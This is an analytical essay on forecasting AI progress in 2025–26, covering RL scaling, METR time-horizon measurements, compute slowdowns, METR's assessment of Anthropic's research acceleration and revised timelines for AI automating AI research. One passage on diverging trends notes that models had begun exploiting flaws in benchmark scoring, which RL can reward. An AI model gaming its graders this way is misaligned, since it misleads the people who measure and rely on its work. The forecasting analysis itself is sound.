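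One reply is that more inference cannot replace training, because each model reaches a point where further reasoning stops helping, and RL raises that point. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off after a certain number of tokens and that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget, which supports the claim for training in general. Epoch AI agreed that RL had enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not do with any amount of reasoning. It also agreed with Ord that models do these tasks largely by producing longer outputs.

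Some evidence suggests that RL does not raise the ceiling on what models can do. Nesov cited a study that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them between 8 and 400 attempts, and further RL did not raise the number of attempts at which this happened. RL may therefore mostly make models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. But the training runs in that study lasted only 150 to 450 steps, so they are weak evidence about runs as large as pretraining. Greater reliability can also be worth a lot even if the ceiling stays the same, because a company often cannot tell which of 400 answers is correct.

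Another reply is that costs are falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. If prices keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimated, something that costs 100 times too much today will become affordable in two to three years. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but are more brittle elsewhere.

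Inference spending may also be rising because models are doing larger tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Greenblatt proposed measuring cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. If a model completes tasks twice as long at twice the cost, that fraction stays the same and the improvement can be repeated. If the fraction rises, the gap between the model's cost and the human's shrinks, which limits how long such improvements can continue. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was repeatable in this sense, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but illustrated the point with invented data. The distinction is sound and weakens Ord's conclusion, but whether it describes 2025 depends on how fast cost grew relative to time horizon, which the post did not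 measure.

### How much larger a final training run could get

The catch-up argument assumes that RL can't use more compute than the largest training run, but a company could make that run larger by moving compute from other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (the latter two are Chinese companies). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

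In principle, OpenAI could therefore have made its final runs ten times larger without buying more chips, which equals 20 months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. But it would have had to give up the experiments that produce better algorithms and training methods. Doubling the final runs' share of compute spending to about a fifth is more realistic, and equals six months of growth. The room to expand final runs may also be smaller than these shares suggest, because they measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. RL also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so a company that moves chips from pretraining to RL gets fewer operations from them.

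Moving compute into final runs makes the end of the fast period less abrupt but does not prevent it, because companies can do this only once, just as they can move compute from pretraining to RL only once.

### The forecast of a slowdown in 2026–27

In early 2026, after METR had updated its estimates, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. The post predicted a gradual slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027, because RL probably could not keep scaling at its recent rate for much more than a year. It estimated that the fast period put progress two years ahead of the old trend, and the arithmetic is right. Time horizons double 6.9 times in two years at the 3.5-month rate, compared with 3.4 times at the seven-month rate. The extra 3.4 doublings make time horizons about 11 times longer and would have taken another two years on the old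 trend. If the growth rate falls evenly through 2026, the lead grows by another six months.

This is much more than the September 2025 estimate of under a year, mostly because the measured pace was faster. Greenblatt's doubling times of 185 and 135 days, applied to all of 2024 and 2025, give a gain of only about eight months. Only two of those months come from counting two full years instead of stopping in the summer of 2025.

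RL probably does not explain all of the speed-up. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, so reasoning models were available for only about 16 months of the two years. *METR Time Horizons* also found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. If both measures really sped up before o1, something besides reasoning models was contributing, and its effect would not necessarily end when RL catches up. The date of the change is uncertain, though, because METR had few models from that period.

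Although the post expected a slowdown, its median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI, was still about three years away. It calculated that if the fast pace lasted through 2027, models would have a time horizon of around six months in early 2028, probably enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. With the gradual slowdown it expected, the horizon would be about one month.

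The two trends could also continue side by side. One suggestion from spring 2025 was that time horizons would keep doubling every three to four months on well-defined, automatically scored tasks, because these suit RL, while ability on more realistic work followed the seven-month trend. Most of METR's tasks are of the first kind. Models had also begun to exploit flaws in the scoring, which RL can reward but which doesn't help with real work. If the trends split this way, METR's time horizons would overstate how close AI is to replacing engineers. The gap would narrow if companies learned to apply RL to messier work.

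### If total compute slows as well

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens to the long-run trend when total compute slows. Their model makes the time horizon *Y* depend on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, while *A* improves with the compute *E* that companies spend on experiments:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

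*β* measures how much harder, if at all, ideas get to find as *A* rises. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at *λ/β* times that rate. Both the time horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that requires their growth rates to be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

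They then applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Stricter requirements are delayed more because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period.

The model assumes that compute for experiments, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. It therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips, so the delays apply only if nothing like AI 2027's takeoff begins first. Leaving out human labour has less effect on the result. When Whitfill and colleagues included it, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They also tested the assumed relationship between compute and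 time horizon on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It held fairly well over four orders of magnitude but flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays would be longer.

This model does not treat RL separately, and it has trouble explaining the speed-up. In 2024 and 2025 time horizons grew about tenfold a year on METR's updated figures, while compute had historically grown only three- to fourfold a year. The model can still fit these figures if the speed-up was a one-time gain, because growth in time horizons would return to its old proportion to compute growth once RL had caught up. The gain would then bring forward by more than two years any milestone that falls after growth in total compute slows. For example, if compute growth halves and each doubling of the time horizon takes 14 months, the 3.4 extra doublings from the fast period save four years.

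## What 2026 showed and how the forecasts changed

METR changed its tasks in January 2026, just when forecasters needed steady measurements to see whether progress was slowing. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

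METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. Compared with a trend of doubling every 196 days, two years of doubling every 109 days would put progress 19 months ahead, and two years of doubling every 89 days would put it 29 months ahead. The estimated size of any temporary gain therefore differs by ten months depending on which version of the measurements a forecaster uses.

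The longest horizon estimates were the least certain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval from under three hours to over twelve. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the newsletter Understanding AI cautioned that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. From 5.3 hours in late 2025, the best models would pass that limit in under five months if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and in ten months if it doubled every 196. At either pace, the tasks would no longer reliably measure the best models by 2027, when *METR Time Horizons* predicted that seven-month doublings would return. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues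 (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

### What sped up, and where

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, to four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. To test the curves the way forecasters use them, the study fitted each one to early data, checked its predictions against the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

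Progress had sped up on three of the four metrics. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. On any single metric, several accelerating curves fit about as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to be confident of detecting a change.

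The study can't show how much of the steeper slope came from RL compute. Within a few months, companies used more RL, had models write out their reasoning, and spent more on inference, so the newer models differ from their predecessors in all three ways. Separating these causes would require models that had a lot of RL but give short answers, or little RL but give long ones. The study also can't confirm the catch-up argument, because none of its eight curves has a fast stretch followed by a return to the old pace.

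The three metrics that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that such checks help both during RL and when the model is put to work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt described how a model can write a test suite for a large software project and then keep improving its program against the tests, so that an occasional bad decision rarely ruins the result. For software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, Greenblatt estimated that public models in March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected it to be about four times as long.

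The models' performance was uneven in Greenblatt's own trials. Using a system built to direct several AI agents, they did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on two huge software projects. On a hard AI research task, which was also easy to check, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. Greenblatt suspected that this judgement comes mainly from pretraining, or from RL in the particular field, and that pretraining had been advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

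These results led Greenblatt to raise the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, more than reversing the cut of September 2025. Greenblatt had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because progress in 2025 had used up easy gains in RL. In the new forecast, Greenblatt still considered that effect real but smaller than others, including a large increase in training compute that was expected to go mostly to pretraining.

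There were some signs of such an increase. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic credited human research and kept the details secret. Greenblatt guessed that larger or better pretraining explained the jump and put the training run at around 1e27 FLOP. But that is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute would predict for 2026, and the split between pretraining and RL can't be worked out from the total. If pretraining did improve quickly, it could have kept overall progress fast even while gains from RL were shrinking, and a benchmark trend would look the same whether or not they were.

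### The forecasts from April to August

The AI Futures Project had built its model on METR's time horizons, so the new measurements changed its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that time horizons were currently doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, because Time Horizon 1.1 gave a faster trend and new models had stayed on it. A faster current pace is compatible with Kokotajlo's earlier view that the RL-era pace was temporary, but the model had no term for RL, so it could not make the pace fall later.

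After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. This removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace. The revision was not based on the trend, and it shows how much the forecast date depended on a requirement that nobody could measure.

By August the group had looked for a better anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, objected to time horizons because nobody knows which one an Automated Coder needs, and because of the dispute over superexponential growth. They added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Without AI it equals one, so the method extends the growth of uplift minus one. If uplift is *u* today,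 has to reach *U*, and the excess over one doubles every *d* months, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. The doubling time is the weakest of these estimates. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 after correcting for Mythos Preview arriving ahead of trend. A doubling time of 3.5 months shortens the forecast to 15 months and moves the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

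RL compute is even harder to see in this method than in the old one. More RL produces better coding models, which raise uplift. The forecaster then extrapolates the growth in uplift, including any part that came from a one-time RL scale-up.

The August forecasters wrote that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught", and they began to display ECI scores instead of effective compute. In their model, though, every order of magnitude of training compute still added the same number of ECI points, whatever kind of training it was used for. Halstead noted that the model's inputs did not properly account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", meaning unused room for gains from pretraining, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

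The August update also added the retraining time that made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecast dates for coding automation moved slightly earlier, and the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed of AI 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated about 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and they still expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold progress back.

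### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of AI progress in 2026 comes from inside one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

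The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models ruled this out.

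METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports METR's tentative judgement that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this would keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The redacted material included the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration.

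METR could examine RL directly. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes lists metrics on pretraining, RL and "training compute in each domain" among the data that Anthropic offered. However, the headline estimate covers all causes of progress together. Steady growth in total training compute also does not rule out an RL effect, because RL's share of the total can still rise.

These figures do not show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast for 2026. Even the estimate for all developers is 40% above the earlier pace, and most of that earlier period already fell within the fast trend that began in 2024. This is strong evidence against the forecast of slower overall progress, but it counts less against the catch-up argument, since AI assistance or better pretraining could have made up for weaker growth in RL.

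### A late RL speed-up, or AI doing research

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested that RL may explain Anthropic's acceleration after all, because large-scale reasoning RL may have reached Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI. The industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, but that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in a similar way until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry's pace doubling twice.

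This explanation fits the timing, and it would help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR counts every developer. It is also partly compatible with METR's account, in which other factors mattered more at first. The two accounts differ on why progress was still fast in October 2026. If RL was the cause, Anthropic's pace should hold roughly steady and then fall as RL compute catches up. If AI assistance was the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. A year of noisy scores is too short to tell whether progress is steady at a faster pace or still accelerating, so METR's answer rests largely on the evidence Anthropic removed.

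Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questioned AI's share on different grounds. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli used a model of Greenblatt's in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, research compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. When Tadepalli allowed for such growth, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. Because Tadepalli inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, the argument shows that 80% could easily be too high but doesn't establish the right number.

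### The November forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out what it would imply for researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treated capabilities as the product of training compute and software, as the AI Futures Model does. Suppose each had supplied half of the earlier progress. To double total progress while compute grows at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four- to ninefold. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra settled on an uplift of perhaps ten, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work per calendar day.

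Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which agrees surprisingly well. Four months earlier, in July, METR (2026) had arrived at a much lower estimate by considering an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. If researchers had spent half their time coding, that rise gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. The uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Even these figures may be too high, because AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. Using Cotra's own steps, an uplift of 2.8 makes software improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast. Models improved between July and October, but the gap between the estimates is wide enough that at least one of the methods is probably far off.

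Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research by more than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so if it stopped at tenfold, progress would speed up and then slow down. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

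The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four days after Cotra's post. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, a level AI 2027 had projected for five months later. Their August model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of reaching that level by November at less than 4%. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had previously given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

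They reached the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

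The last method gives the earliest date because it includes how further automation would change the pace of research. It gives later dates if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, since they share much of their evidence and most of it comes from one company.

None of these methods asks how fast RL compute is growing. They start from the pace of progress or from AI's contribution to research, and the group named METR's report as the biggest single reason for its update. The 1.7 is about what METR's central figures imply, because 80% of a 0.9 increase is 0.72. Other inputs give much less:

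| Overall pace, compared with before | AI responsible for 80% of the increase | AI responsible for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Anthropic) | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the lower row would have been little surprise. The straight-line method does not require AI's share. It assumes only that the pace since late 2025 will last through 2027. If Anthropic gained that pace by scaling up RL later than OpenAI did, that assumption is open to the same objection as the four-month doubling times of 2025.
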